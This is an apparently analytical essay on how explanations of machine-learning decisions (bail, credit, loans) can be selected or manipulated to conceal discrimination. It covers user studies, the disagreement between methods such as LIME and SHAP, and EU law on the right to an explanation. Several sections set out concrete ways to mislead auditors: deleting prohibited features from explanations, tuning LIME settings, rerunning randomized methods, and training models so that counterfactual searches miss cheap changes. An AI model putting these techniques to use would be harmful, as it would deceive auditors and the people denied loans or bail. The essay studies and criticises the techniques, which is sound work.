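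Forty-seven law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, marked which of the 37 features a model should use and which it should leave out. They objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use prior jail terms and past failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani call the first pair prohibited features and the second pair desired features.

Lakkaraju and Bastani then trained a model that uses race and gender and ignores jail terms and missed court dates. It predicted correctly for 83% of held-out defendants. Because the model is a short set of nested if-then rules, they could show the rules to a separate group and find out how many people would trust the model if they knew how it worked. Students who saw an explanation did not see the rules, so to them the model was a black box.

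The model's prediction for a 25-year-old father on low wages who pays no rent, has no criminal record and faces a felony charge depends on his race. It predicts that he is risky if he is African American, because one of its rules covers African American men who pay no rent. Otherwise it predicts that he is not risky, because he has no prior convictions.

Lakkaraju and Bastani generated the explanations by adapting MUSE, a method that explains a black box with nested rules. MUSE collects conditions that occur often in the data and picks a set of rules that scores well on fidelity and readability. To produce a misleading explanation, they deleted every candidate condition that mentions a prohibited feature and added a bonus to the score for each desired feature that appears in a rule. Their method controls only which features a reader sees, whereas LaundryML searches for errors that shrink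 a parity gap.

One of the resulting explanations sorts defendants by their current charge and prior arrests, then predicts risk from factors such as a missed court date. It predicts that the young father is not risky, whatever his race, which contradicts the model if he is African American. The explanation's fidelity is 98.2%, so it contradicts the model on only about 140 of the roughly 8,000 defendants in the test set. Lakkaraju and Bastani don't report how many of these were African American, which the group-by-group comparison in the previous section would check.

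### What the students answered

Forty-one of the students took part in the main test. Each saw either the model or one explanation, chosen at random, with a warning that the explanation showed correlations, not causes. They then answered yes or no when asked if they would trust the model "enough to deploy it".

| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
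|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four features | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of the four | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the desired features | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Fidelity can't explain these differences, since the students least trusted the explanation with the highest fidelity. Their written reasons were also mostly about whether race and gender appeared in an explanation.

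Lakkaraju and Bastani don't give the group sizes, but the percentages of students who trusted the model fit 1 of 11, 1 of 10, 7 of 10 and 8 of 9. These groups total 40, which leaves one student unaccounted for. On these counts, 15 of the 19 students who saw no mention of race or gender trusted the model, compared with 2 of the 21 who did. This main effect is very unlikely to be luck, even with so few people, because random assignment would produce a split this lopsided only about once in 100,000 tries if the explanations made no difference.

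The finer comparisons are much weaker. Chance would produce a difference as large as eight of nine against seven of ten about a third of the time, so the study doesn't establish that adding the desired features raises trust. The paper's headline figure, a 9.8-fold increase in trust, is also fragile. It is eight ninths divided by one eleventh, and it would have been 4.9 if one more student had trusted the model itself.

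The effect may also be smaller elsewhere. The same students had earlier picked out race and gender as features to omit, which may have primed them to look for those words. They were not judges, and saying yes in the survey had no consequences. More importantly, the experiment shows that students distrust a model when they see race in its rules, but not whether they can tell a discriminatory use of race from a harmless one, because none of the four groups saw a fair model.

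### When an acceptable-looking explanation must exist

Theorem 3.2 gives conditions under which a provider is certain to have an explanation like the ones that misled the students. Call a model or explanation acceptable if it includes the desired features and omits the prohibited ones. Let $L(F,G)$ be the share of cases on which $F$ and $G$ disagree, so that an explanation's fidelity is one minus its $L$. The theorem uses these quantities:

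- $L(E,B)$ is the error of $E$, the best explanation of the black box $B$ when any feature may appear.
- $\epsilon_R = L(B_+,B)$, the restriction error, is how often $B$ disagrees with $B_+$, the acceptable model closest to it.
- $\epsilon_A = L(E_+,B_+) - L(E',B_+)$ is the extra error from explaining $B_+$ in acceptable terms. Here $E'$ is the best explanation of $B_+$, and $E_+$ is the best acceptable one. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, but the proof needs this one.)
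- $\epsilon_+$ is the largest error the audience will tolerate.

If people would distrust $B$ on seeing how it works, and

$$L(E,B) + 2\epsilon_R + \epsilon_A \leq \epsilon_+,$$

then the explanation $E_+$ can mislead them, because it omits the prohibited features and is still faithful enough to pass. The proof rests on the fact that disagreements at most add up. If $F$ differs from $G$ on 2% of cases and $G$ from $H$ on 3%, then $F$ differs from $H$ on no more than 5%. Therefore

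$$\begin{aligned} L(E_+,B) &\leq L(E_+,B_+) + \epsilon_R \\ &= L(E',B_+) + \epsilon_A + \epsilon_R \\ &\leq L(E,B_+) + \epsilon_A + \epsilon_R \\ &\leq L(E,B) + \epsilon_A + 2\epsilon_R. \end{aligned}$$

The third line holds because $E'$ is the best explanation of $B_+$, so $E$ can't be better. The restriction error appears twice because we replace $B$ with $B_+$ and later switch back.

In the first section's example, $L(E,B)$ was 5%, $\epsilon_R$ was 3% and $\epsilon_A$ was 1%, which gives 12%. If the audience tolerates an error of only 8%, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a misleading explanation exists. One may still exist, because the sum assumes that the disagreements combine in the worst possible way. A provider would skip the theorem anyway, build the explanation and measure its fidelity.

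The restriction error is more useful to an auditor because it also limits how high an acceptable explanation's fidelity can be. An explanation without race and gender is a model without them, so it can't agree with $B$ more often than $B_+$ does. If $B_+$ disagrees with $B$ on 100 of 1,000 defendants, no acceptable explanation has a fidelity above 90%, and an auditor who requires 95% will reject every acceptable explanation.

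Lakkaraju and Bastani attribute small restriction errors to proxies, such as a postcode that reveals race. The two identical features in the first section are the extreme case. But the restriction error is also small when the prohibited feature decides few cases. Suppose a model jails 15 of 1,000 defendants purely because of their race and judges everyone else on their record. Even without a proxy for race, an explanation that mentions only the record has a fidelity of 98.5%, so requiring high fidelity would not protect those 15 people.

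### Later experiments with readers

If people judge a model by the features listed in its explanation, they should miss discrimination that works through a proxy, even when the explanation is accurate. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 350 people who predicted whether borrowers would repay small loans on time. Participants saw predictions from a model that was biased against women, either directly through gender or through the borrower's university, since some of the universities were women's colleges. Some participants also saw how much each feature had contributed to the prediction.

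These explanations made people more likely to call the model unfair when gender was on the list, but not when the university was. One participant wrote of an applicant from a women's college that she "didn't go to a good college". The explanations led people to accept fewer women in both versions, including the one where they made people more likely to call the model unfair. Participants who had the explanations rated the model as less fair and accepted more women when Goyal and colleagues told them about the model's bias and which universities were mostly female.

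*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) comes closest to the bail study. Its model predicts that Black men will fail the bar exam and that everybody else will pass. It is right 93.7% of the time, less often than if it predicted that everyone passes (94.8%). All 83 participants saw eight candidates' profiles with the model's predictions. One group also saw accuracy statistics, and another saw both those statistics and charts of the candidate's features and the real exam results of similar candidates. All of this was true, but none of it revealed how the model worked.

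People who saw everything agreed with the model on 83% of candidates, compared with about 70% in the other groups, and they trusted it more than those who saw only the profiles and predictions. Nobody correctly described what drove the predictions, and only three people got part of it. Ratings of racial fairness rose with the extra material, but ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics didn't change significantly. The study supports the bail study's finding that a provider can raise trust in a discriminatory model by selecting true statements about it. But the effect was much smaller, and it came from giving people more information, whereas the provider in the bail study left something out.

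*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) was the largest of these studies and found the smallest effects. Its experiments, with 818 people, used a loan model that approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women. One experiment changed only the display, adding more graphs for one group and removing clutter for another. The busier display lowered perceived bias and raised trust by 0.20 standard deviations, so a random person who saw it would report more trust than a random person who saw the simpler one about 56% of the time. Both displays still showed sex as a feature, so the manipulation was far milder than deleting it. The researchers also gave some people a fair model, and a number of them called it discriminatory just because sex and age were among its inputs. The law students may have judged the bail model in the same way.

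People also struggle to tell when an explanation is wrong. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants used feature attributions of varying correctness to predict a simulated AI's decisions. Fewer participants predicted well when the attributions were less correct, but participants' ratings of the explanations matched their performance only when the attributions were fully correct. In *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), language models wrote persuasive explanations for wrong answers. More than 200 participants trusted these almost as much as ordinary explanations of right answers, especially when they cited evidence in a neutral tone. That experiment tested false advice, not a hidden feature, so it is only indirectly relevant to the bail result.

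### Letting users ask their own questions

Lakkaraju and Bastani propose letting people query the model in several ways instead of giving them one explanation. A judge could ask MUSE how the model treats defendants of different races and get separate rules for each race. The researchers tried this with the six students who had not taken part in the main test, and only one trusted the model.

One of six is close to the 9.1% who trusted the model after seeing its rules, but with a sample this small, the true rate could be almost anything up to about 60%. The students also had a tool that hadn't been manipulated, and they already knew they cared about race. A provider who supplies the tool could delete race from its answers, just as Lakkaraju and Bastani deleted it from the explanations.

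Larger experiments suggest that even explanation tools not designed to mislead can make people more likely to accept wrong advice. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, asked 306 people to judge loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Some could also use a dashboard with several kinds of explanation, including a tool for changing an applicant's details and seeing the new prediction. Others got the same explanations through a chat interface. When participants had been right and the AI was wrong, those without explanations kept their own answer 57% of the time, compared with 29% for those with the dashboard and 11% for those with a chat assistant run by a language model. The researchers suspect that exploring the explanations gave people a false sense of understanding the system.

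People who see several explanations may still not act on a conflict between them. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), some participants using a dashboard ignored whichever explanation disagreed with their first interpretation. One said they could not make sense of the feature attributions and relied on a different chart, drawing conclusions that the chart did not support.

People did better in a study where they knew that the model made mistakes. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026), Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues gave 42 people a deliberately poor model of bicycle rentals, graphs of how it used each feature, and 16 practice cases with the correct answers. On new cases, their average error was 99 rentals, compared with 121 for the model. A chat assistant helped no more than a fixed page of questions and answers. Everyone had the graphs, so the experiment can't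 separate their effect from the effects of practice or common sense about cycling. A refused applicant or a jailed defendant gets no practice cases and usually has no correct answers to check the model against.

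## One decision, several explanation methods, and what European law demands

Lakkaraju and Bastani adapted an explanation method to keep race and gender out of its output. A provider may not need to adapt a method, because standard methods with ordinary settings already give different explanations of the same decision. Bordt and colleagues showed this on the Adult Income data. They trained a gradient-boosted tree, which is a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. It predicted correctly for 87% of held-out people. They then ran four explanation methods on its prediction for one person.

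One version of SHAP attributed much of the prediction to the person's age. DiCE, which derives a feature's importance from the changes that would reverse the decision, ranked capital gains as the most important feature. LIME and a second version of SHAP each produced yet another pattern. The researchers used the settings suggested in the software documentation where there were any. They published the same comparison for the first six people in the test set, so their findings didn't depend on one unusual case.

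### Each method answers a different question

Suppose a bank's model scores applicants on income and savings, and one applicant is refused because she is 4 points short of approval. Earning 1,000 euros more would raise her score by 3 points and earning 1,000 euros less would lower it by 3, but any further change in income would make no difference. Each 1,000 euros of savings is worth 2 points, however much she has.

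The input gradient measures how fast the score changes at her current position, so it gives 3 for income and 2 for savings. SHAP compares her with other people, and if the comparison is with an applicant who has 2,000 euros more of each, it attributes −3 to income and −4 to savings. A method that looks for ways to reverse the decision would also favour savings, because extra income alone can add only 3 of the 4 points she needs. All three calculations are correct, but only the gradient ranks income above savings.

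Bordt and colleagues argue that the provider decides what an explanation measures by choosing the method. This is their answer to readers they expect to object that comparing methods that measure different things is unfair. They liken the problem to clustering, where a program sorts data into groups and no correct grouping exists to check the result against. Researchers can rule out methods whose output barely depends on the model, but many reasonable ones remain. One survey they cite fits 25 methods into a single framework.

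The applicant's purpose sometimes settles which explanation method to use. If she wants to know how to get the loan, the gradient is a poor guide, because the bank would still refuse her if she doubled her income. But the bank chooses the method, and it may have a different purpose.

### How LIME's settings change the result

Someone who has chosen a method can still choose its settings. For LIME, Bordt and colleagues name the kernel width $\sigma$, which controls how much distant cases count, and the number of altered cases.

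The same applicant shows what the width does. Let LIME change her income and her savings by −2,000, −1,000, 0, 1,000 or 2,000 euros, which gives 25 combinations. If we use all 25 and measure $\sigma$ in thousands of euros, the best-fitting coefficient for income is

$$\frac{3w_1 + 6w_2}{w_1 + 4w_2}, \qquad w_1 = e^{-1/\sigma^2}, \quad w_2 = e^{-4/\sigma^2},$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weights for changes of 1,000 and 2,000 euros. The coefficient for savings is 2 at every width, because savings has the same effect everywhere. With a width of 1,000 euros, income gets 2.75 and comes first. With a width of 3,000 euros, it gets 1.89 and comes second. The narrow kernel concentrates on the steep part of the income curve, and the wide one includes more of the flat part. If the bank limits the explanation to one feature, the width decides which feature the applicant hears about.

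LIME samples altered cases at random, so the number of cases matters. With the wide kernel and 100 draws from the 25 combinations, income comes first by chance in about one run in ten, but with 1,000 draws this almost never happens. Even a very large sample, though, only makes the answer more precise for the chosen width. Bordt and colleagues mention research on principled ways to choose the width, so some choices are easier to defend than others.

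### How often methods disagree in practice

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured how common such conflicts are. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at three American companies, all of whom used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their work. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. Twenty-four thought the numbers from different methods were not directly comparable. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome.

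The researchers turned these concerns into six measures. Suppose one explanation of a refusal lists income (against the applicant), debt (against) and length of employment (in her favour), in that order. A second lists income, length of employment and debt, all against her. The table applies the measures to these two lists, with $k = 3$ top features.

| Measure | What it computes | Value here |
|---|---|---|
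| Feature agreement | Share of the top $k$ features that appear in both lists | 3/3 |
| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both lists at the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both lists with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that appear in both lists with the same position and sign | 1/3 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two rankings of selected features, from −1 to 1 | 0.5 |
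| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of selected features that both explanations put in the same order | 2/3 |

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP (a sampling version of SHAP), the input gradient and three variants of it. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, gradient × input multiplies each feature's gradient by the feature's value, and integrated gradients accumulates the gradient along a path from a baseline to the input being explained. For the methods with an adjustable number of samples, the researchers either added samples until the results stabilized or used far more than earlier work recommended, so random sampling explains little of the disagreement they found.

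For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for multiple defendants. On short news texts, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. But on COMPAS and on German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, the gradient was consistently close to SmoothGrad, and gradient × input was close to integrated gradients.

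The highest and lowest agreement between explanation methods both occurred on images. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both used large image regions as features. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

The somewhat higher feature agreement on COMPAS means little, because the dataset has only seven features and the researchers compared the top five. Two lists of five out of seven must share at least three features, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.6, and random lists would average 0.71. Rank agreement, by contrast, can exaggerate disagreement, because it counts a feature that moves from third to fourth place as a complete mismatch. The researchers found slightly less disagreement when they tried more lenient measures. The German Credit results also come from weak models. The neural network was right for 64%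 of test cases, while calling everybody a good risk would be right for about 70%.

Sarpong and Commey object that many reported disagreements are not real conflicts, since the gradient and KernelSHAP compute different quantities and shouldn't be expected to agree. They would first check that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, then compare their baselines and how they treat absent features, and then measure the approximation error. They would count a difference as a substantive disagreement only if it remained after these checks. This is good advice for an engineer, but it doesn't help a refused applicant, who sees one explanation and has no say in which quantity the bank computes.

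Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 people, about half of them academics, to choose between conflicting explanations of a COMPAS prediction. They picked KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient × input 7.0%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Choosing by intuition is risky if the explanation is meant to reveal something unexpected, such as a reliance on race.

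Fourteen participants said they encountered such conflicts in their daily work. Half of them relied on personal rules of thumb, 36% had no clear way to decide, and 14% used a measure such as fidelity. The paper's headline figure, that 86% use ad hoc heuristics or are unsure, therefore describes 12 of 14 people. Using a measure doesn't necessarily resolve the conflict, since *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* finds similar disagreement among the measures.

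### Picking the convenient explanation

These data scientists had no obvious reason to prefer a misleading answer. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) consider providers who do. They focus on what a provider can do after training without changing the model or the data, because whoever produces the explanation may not control either. The provider can switch to another method, change the settings or the software, or rerun a randomized method until it gets a result it likes.

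Switching methods between applicants might attract attention, because a chart of feature attributions looks nothing like a suggested change in income. Changing a method's settings or rerunning it does not change the format. In the LIME example with a wide kernel and 100 draws, a bank that wanted income to rank first would have about a 90% chance of getting that result at least once in twenty runs.

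Goethals and colleagues sort providers' possible motives into three groups, two of which are avoiding liability and promoting beliefs. To avoid liability, a provider may want to hide discrimination or, like the maker of a self-driving car after an accident, select an explanation that blames outside factors. To promote a belief, a campaigner with a model of how well immigrants integrate could stress language skills and leave out government support. An employer could give useful advice to the applicants it likes and tell the others to change things they can't change, even if the model treats everyone alike.

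The remaining motive is profit. A recruitment site could tell a rejected candidate that knowing the programming language Python would have got them an interview, and show an advertisement for a Python course beside that explanation. A hospital could favour explanations that point towards expensive treatments, and an insurer could favour explanations that point towards cheaper ones.

These scenarios are imagined, so they show what a provider could gain by selecting explanations but not how often providers do so. Goethals and colleagues also note that some providers might select explanations for good reasons, such as to avoid reinforcing a stereotype. They doubt that a company should make that decision unsupervised.

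### When the provider and the recipient want different things

Bordt and colleagues conclude that local post-hoc explanations don't serve their legal purpose when the two sides have opposed interests. They describe that purpose as building trust and letting people act, either by contesting a decision or by doing better next time. Both require the explanation to be true. We come to trust a human expert's explanations partly because we can test them over a long relationship, and the expert would lose our trust by giving a false one. A refused applicant often deals with the bank only once and can't test what it tells her. The bank can choose from many plausible explanations, none of them uniquely correct, so she has little basis for objecting to the one it picks.

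One of their experiments shows how little a recipient may be able to learn from an explanation. They trained a classifier on breast cancer data with the correct diagnoses, and it reached 96% accuracy. When they retrained it on random diagnoses, its accuracy was 36%, but the SHAP explanations from the two versions were hard to tell apart.

They argue that bringing in an auditor doesn't make the explanation useful. The auditor needs to submit cases and see the decisions even to check that an explanation relates to the model at all. But an auditor who can do this can choose cases that test the decisions directly for discrimination, and she no longer needs the bank's explanation. If she also gets the source code and training data, she can check that the bank ran a standard explanation method properly, but she still can't show that another method would have been more correct. They therefore call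 explanations in adversarial contexts "either trivial or harmful".

The argument about auditors seems a little too strong. An auditor with limited time can use an explanation to decide where to look. The explanation is also a statement by the bank, which the auditor can compare with the model's behaviour and hold against the bank if the two conflict. However, this works only if the explanation can be tested. "Your income contributed −3" is hard to refute without the method and its settings, while an auditor can check "you would have received the loan with 2,000 euros more in savings" with one query to the model.

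Bordt and colleagues don't extend their criticism to cooperative contexts. A team that debugs its own model can run several methods, investigate the differences and discard explanations that don't help. Bordt and colleagues also give the example of a company that develops a skin cancer system with the doctors who will use it. Interests that align during development can diverge later, as the hospital and insurer scenarios suggest, so the same explanation method may be useful to developers but unreliable as a justification to patients.

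### What European law requires

Laws could limit the provider's freedom by specifying what an explanation must contain. The main European rules are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A company may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

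Article 15(1)(h) entitles people who face such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Neither article mentions an explanation. The word appears in recital 71, which is part of the regulation's preamble and is not binding in the way that articles are. In 2022 Bordt and colleagues wrote that the GDPR contained no general right to an explanation and that the EU's highest court would have to decide what it did require.

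In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of what European law demands of explanations for automated decisions. A mobile phone company had refused a customer in Austria a contract for 10 euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had judged her not creditworthy. When she asked how the agency reached this result, it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent even suggested that her credit standing was very good. The agency argued that trade secrecy meant it did not have to say more.

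The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to a person's data, so that she can understand which of her data it used. A complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation doesn't satisfy this requirement, and the complexity of the model doesn't excuse the company from meeting it. Dun & Bradstreet had to explain any difference between the result it had communicated and the result of the actual profiling.

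The words "actually applied" rule out an invented account, and perhaps also an attribution that describes a convenient substitute for the model. But the Court didn't prescribe a method. It suggested that a national court could accept information about how far a change in the person's data would have led to a different result. Many such changes can exist for one person, so the bank can still choose which to report. In the savings example, it could truthfully mention 2,000 euros more in savings, or 1,000 euros more in both savings and income.

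The case is also some evidence that explanations can help people in disputes. The customer had no access to the model, but the Vienna court could point out that the agency's account contradicted the refusal. If a provider selects an explanation that is true and consistent with the decision, a court has no such contradiction to find.

The Vienna court worried that companies could give false information if nobody could check it. Its expert had proposed that the customer receive the formula, the value assigned to each of her data, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice did not adopt this proposal. It ruled that a company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give it to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see.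 It also found that an Austrian provision that generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR. The ruling lets an independent body see protected material, but its task at that point is to decide on disclosure, not to look for more revealing explanations.

The GDPR right covers only fully automated decisions. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes with the help of a high-risk system, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask the organisation that uses the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The article applies to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as credit assessment and employment, except critical infrastructure, and only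 where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a compliance guide, warns organisations that buy such systems to secure the necessary information from the developer in the contract. Article 86 doesn't specify an explanation method either.

It is not entirely clear when Article 86 of the AI Act takes effect. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, and an amendment known as the AI Omnibus left this unchanged except for provisions with their own dates, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The amendment moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the postponed uses. Article 86 is in the Act's chapter on supervision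 and remedies, not the chapter on high-risk systems, which suggests that it has applied since August 2026. But a lender could argue that a right tied to high-risk systems can't take effect before the rules that define them. The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, but these were not yet law when the AI Omnibus took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

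### Fixing, reporting or combining methods

The law doesn't specify an explanation method, so regulators or companies could choose one before anyone applies for a loan. Goethals and colleagues want governments to agree on which method to use in which situation, give the people affected a say, and require independent audits. They don't expect one method to be best everywhere. Krishna and colleagues recommend first deciding what an explanation is for, then choosing the method that best serves that purpose.

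A useful rule would have to specify the method's settings as well as its name. "Use LIME" would allow both answers in the savings example. "Use LIME with a kernel width of 1,000 euros, 5,000 samples and this random seed" would allow only one, so the bank could no longer rerun the method for each applicant and choose among the results. But a fixed method can still be unsuitable. This one would always put income first for this applicant, although income alone can't get her the loan.

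It also matters who fixes the method. If the bank fixes it in advance, it can no longer tailor the explanation to each applicant, but it could first try many settings on past refusals and adopt the ones that look best on average, so the overall bias would remain. Having a regulator choose the method avoids this, though a bank that knows the required method in advance can still choose or train a model that produces convenient explanations under it.

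Goethals and colleagues suggest a quicker step, requiring providers to disclose their method and settings. Sarpong and Commey's 2026 checklist shows what full disclosure might look like. Its ten items cover the model and output being explained, how the features are defined, the baseline, how absent features are handled, the sampling design, the method's mathematical guarantees, the approximation error, basic checks that the explanation depends on the model, a measure of faithfulness or stability, and known weaknesses. In their example, a report on a credit model states that SHAP used 14 features and 1,000 reference cases, and warns that two of the features, income and debt-to-income ratio, are correlated.

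The checklist would expose some selective reruns. Its items include the number of samples, the random seeds and, where feasible, an estimate of the variation between runs. In the example with 100 draws, the standard error of the difference between the two coefficients is 0.09, almost as large as the true difference of 0.11, so an honest report would show that the ranking was uncertain. But none of the ten items covers results the provider discarded, so a bank that tried several kernel widths and kept the most convenient one could complete the whole checklist truthfully.

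Sarpong and Commey propose the checklist for research papers. It isn't an established standard, and it doesn't restrict which methods people may use. A ten-item technical report would be a poor reply to a refused applicant, since the Court of Justice requires a concise and intelligible explanation. The report would be more useful to a regulator, who could compare a bank's settings across many applicants and ask why the settings changed.

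A provider that combines several methods still has to choose which ones to include. For the refused applicant, the gradient ranks income first, while SHAP and the reversal method rank savings first, so savings wins a vote by two to one. If the bank adds SmoothGrad with little noise and LIME with a narrow kernel, income wins by three to two. The two added methods contribute almost no new information, because they measure roughly the same thing as the gradient. Averaging the numbers instead of counting votes has a further problem, because the methods express importance in different units.

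*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains the model so that explanation methods agree more about it. The researchers treat the amount of disagreement as something developers can adjust, and explanations as one signal among several for checking a model. This may help a team working on its own model. In a dispute it could make matters worse, because methods can agree without having found the features that matter, and a bank that trained for agreement would remove one of the few warning signs available to an auditor.

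## Counterfactual explanations and the many changes that would reverse a decision

Many different changes would usually have reversed a bank's refusal of a loan, so the bank can choose which true counterfactual explanation to give, even though each is easy to check. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time, without the company disclosing its model. These aims can require different counterfactuals. An applicant who wants the loan needs a change she can make, while one who suspects discrimination needs to know whether her sex or address made a difference.

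### How the search works

Let $f(x')$ be the model's probability of approving a changed application $x'$. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, write the quantity that the search minimises as

$$G(x,x') = \lambda\,\big(f(x')-1\big)^2 + d(x,x').$$

The first term is small when approval is likely, and the second is small when $x'$ is close to the real application $x$. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. If the search ends at an application that the model would still refuse, the program raises $\lambda$ and tries again. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

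$$d(x,x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k},$$

where $\text{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of feature $k$ from its own median in the data. Dividing by it puts euros of income and years of age on a comparable scale. Adding up absolute differences also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

### Three ways to reverse one refusal

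Suppose a bank gives loan applicants 2 points per 1,000 euros of income, subtracts 1 point per 1,000 euros of debt, and subtracts 12 points if they live in a certain district. It approves applicants with at least 50 points. An applicant who earns 35,000 euros, owes 20,000 and lives in the district scores 70 − 20 − 12 = 38 points. She would have received the loan with 6,000 euros more in income, with 12,000 euros less debt, or with an address outside the district.

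All three statements are true, but she learns only from the last one that her address counted against her. If most people in the district belong to an ethnic minority, she may have grounds for complaint, but she would have no reason to suspect this if the bank only told her to earn more.

The distance formula doesn't determine which change the bank should report. If the median absolute deviation is 8,000 euros for income and 10,000 for debt, the income change has a distance of 0.75 and the debt change 1.2. If the bank computes the deviations among refused applicants only and gets 4,000 and 12,000, the distances are 1.5 and 1.0, so repaying debt becomes the closest change. Living in the district is a yes-or-no feature, and if more than half of the applicants have the same answer, its median absolute deviation is zero and the formula would divide by zero. The bank then has to choose a distance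 for the change of address, and a large enough one keeps the address out of the explanation.

The bank can also prevent the search from changing the address. Goethals and colleagues point out that DiCE takes a list of changeable features as a setting, so if the bank removes the sensitive ones, the explanations will never reveal discrimination. Such limits often have an innocent purpose. They improve the explanation as advice, because it is useless to tell someone to change their age or sex, but they also make it weaker evidence about whether the model discriminates.

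### The same freedom on real data

Wachter and colleagues saw the effect of the distance measure when they trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, admission test score and race. They asked what would have to be different for each student to get an average prediction. One black student had a grade average of 3.3 and a test score of 28. An ordinary squared distance gave a grade average of 5.3, which is impossible on the usual four-point scale, and a test score of 28.9. Adjusting for how much each feature varies gave 3.4 and 33.4. The formula above gave 3.3 and 33.5.

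All three counterfactuals also changed the student's race to white, which showed that the model relied on race. If the search had not been allowed to change race, it would have had to change other features instead, and the student would not have learned that race mattered.

Goethals and colleagues compared nine algorithms, some of them versions of the same method, on one refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset with 14 features. One algorithm found no set of changes that would reverse the refusal. Of the others, one changed only the applicant's bank account status, another changed only their other investments, and a third changed all 14 features, including sex. They also report that tests on several other datasets confirmed that a provider can often include a particular feature in an explanation or keep it out.

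On German Credit, which has 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person with a single black-box model. The count alone is limited evidence of the provider's freedom because many counterfactuals can be nearly identical. If 6,000 euros more would reverse a refusal, 6,001 usually would too, and *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) notes that a person may have infinitely many counterfactuals. The Australian example is stronger evidence because its counterfactuals involve different features.

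Counterfactuals also depend on the model. Bordt and colleagues used a gradient-boosted tree with 76% accuracy to generate varied counterfactuals for a typical person in the German Credit dataset. Fewer than half of them also reversed the decision of a logistic regression with 74% accuracy, which had made the same decision about that person. An applicant who spends two years following the bank's advice may therefore still be refused if the bank has since replaced its model.

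Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan warn in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) that counterfactual explanations give decision makers unchecked power. Goethals and colleagues cite their example of a lender that picks the change leading to its most profitable interest rate.

### A cheap option that the usual search misses

So far the bank has only chosen among the counterfactuals of an ordinary model. Slack and colleagues trained models that make the search for counterfactuals misleading. Many search programs start at the applicant's real data and change it in small steps that each lower $G$. They stop when no small step lowers $G$ further, even if a much better solution lies a little further away.

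Suppose a man earns 30,000 euros, and the bank's model would approve him at 31,000. His score dips slightly over the first 500 euros of extra income and then rises steeply. Repaying debt raises his score slowly but steadily, until he qualifies after repaying 20,000 euros. A search that starts from his real data follows the debt route, because a little more income lowers his score, and the resulting advice is to repay 20,000 euros. A search that starts from an income of 30,600 is already past the dip and soon reaches 31,000. The resulting advice, to earn 1,000 euros more, is also correct for him.

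A bank that wants to favour men could train such dips into its model and add 600 euros to men's incomes before it generates their explanations. An auditor who runs the same search on everyone's real data would find that men and women both have to repay about 20,000 euros. An illustration by Slack and colleagues alters a man's age by half a year instead.

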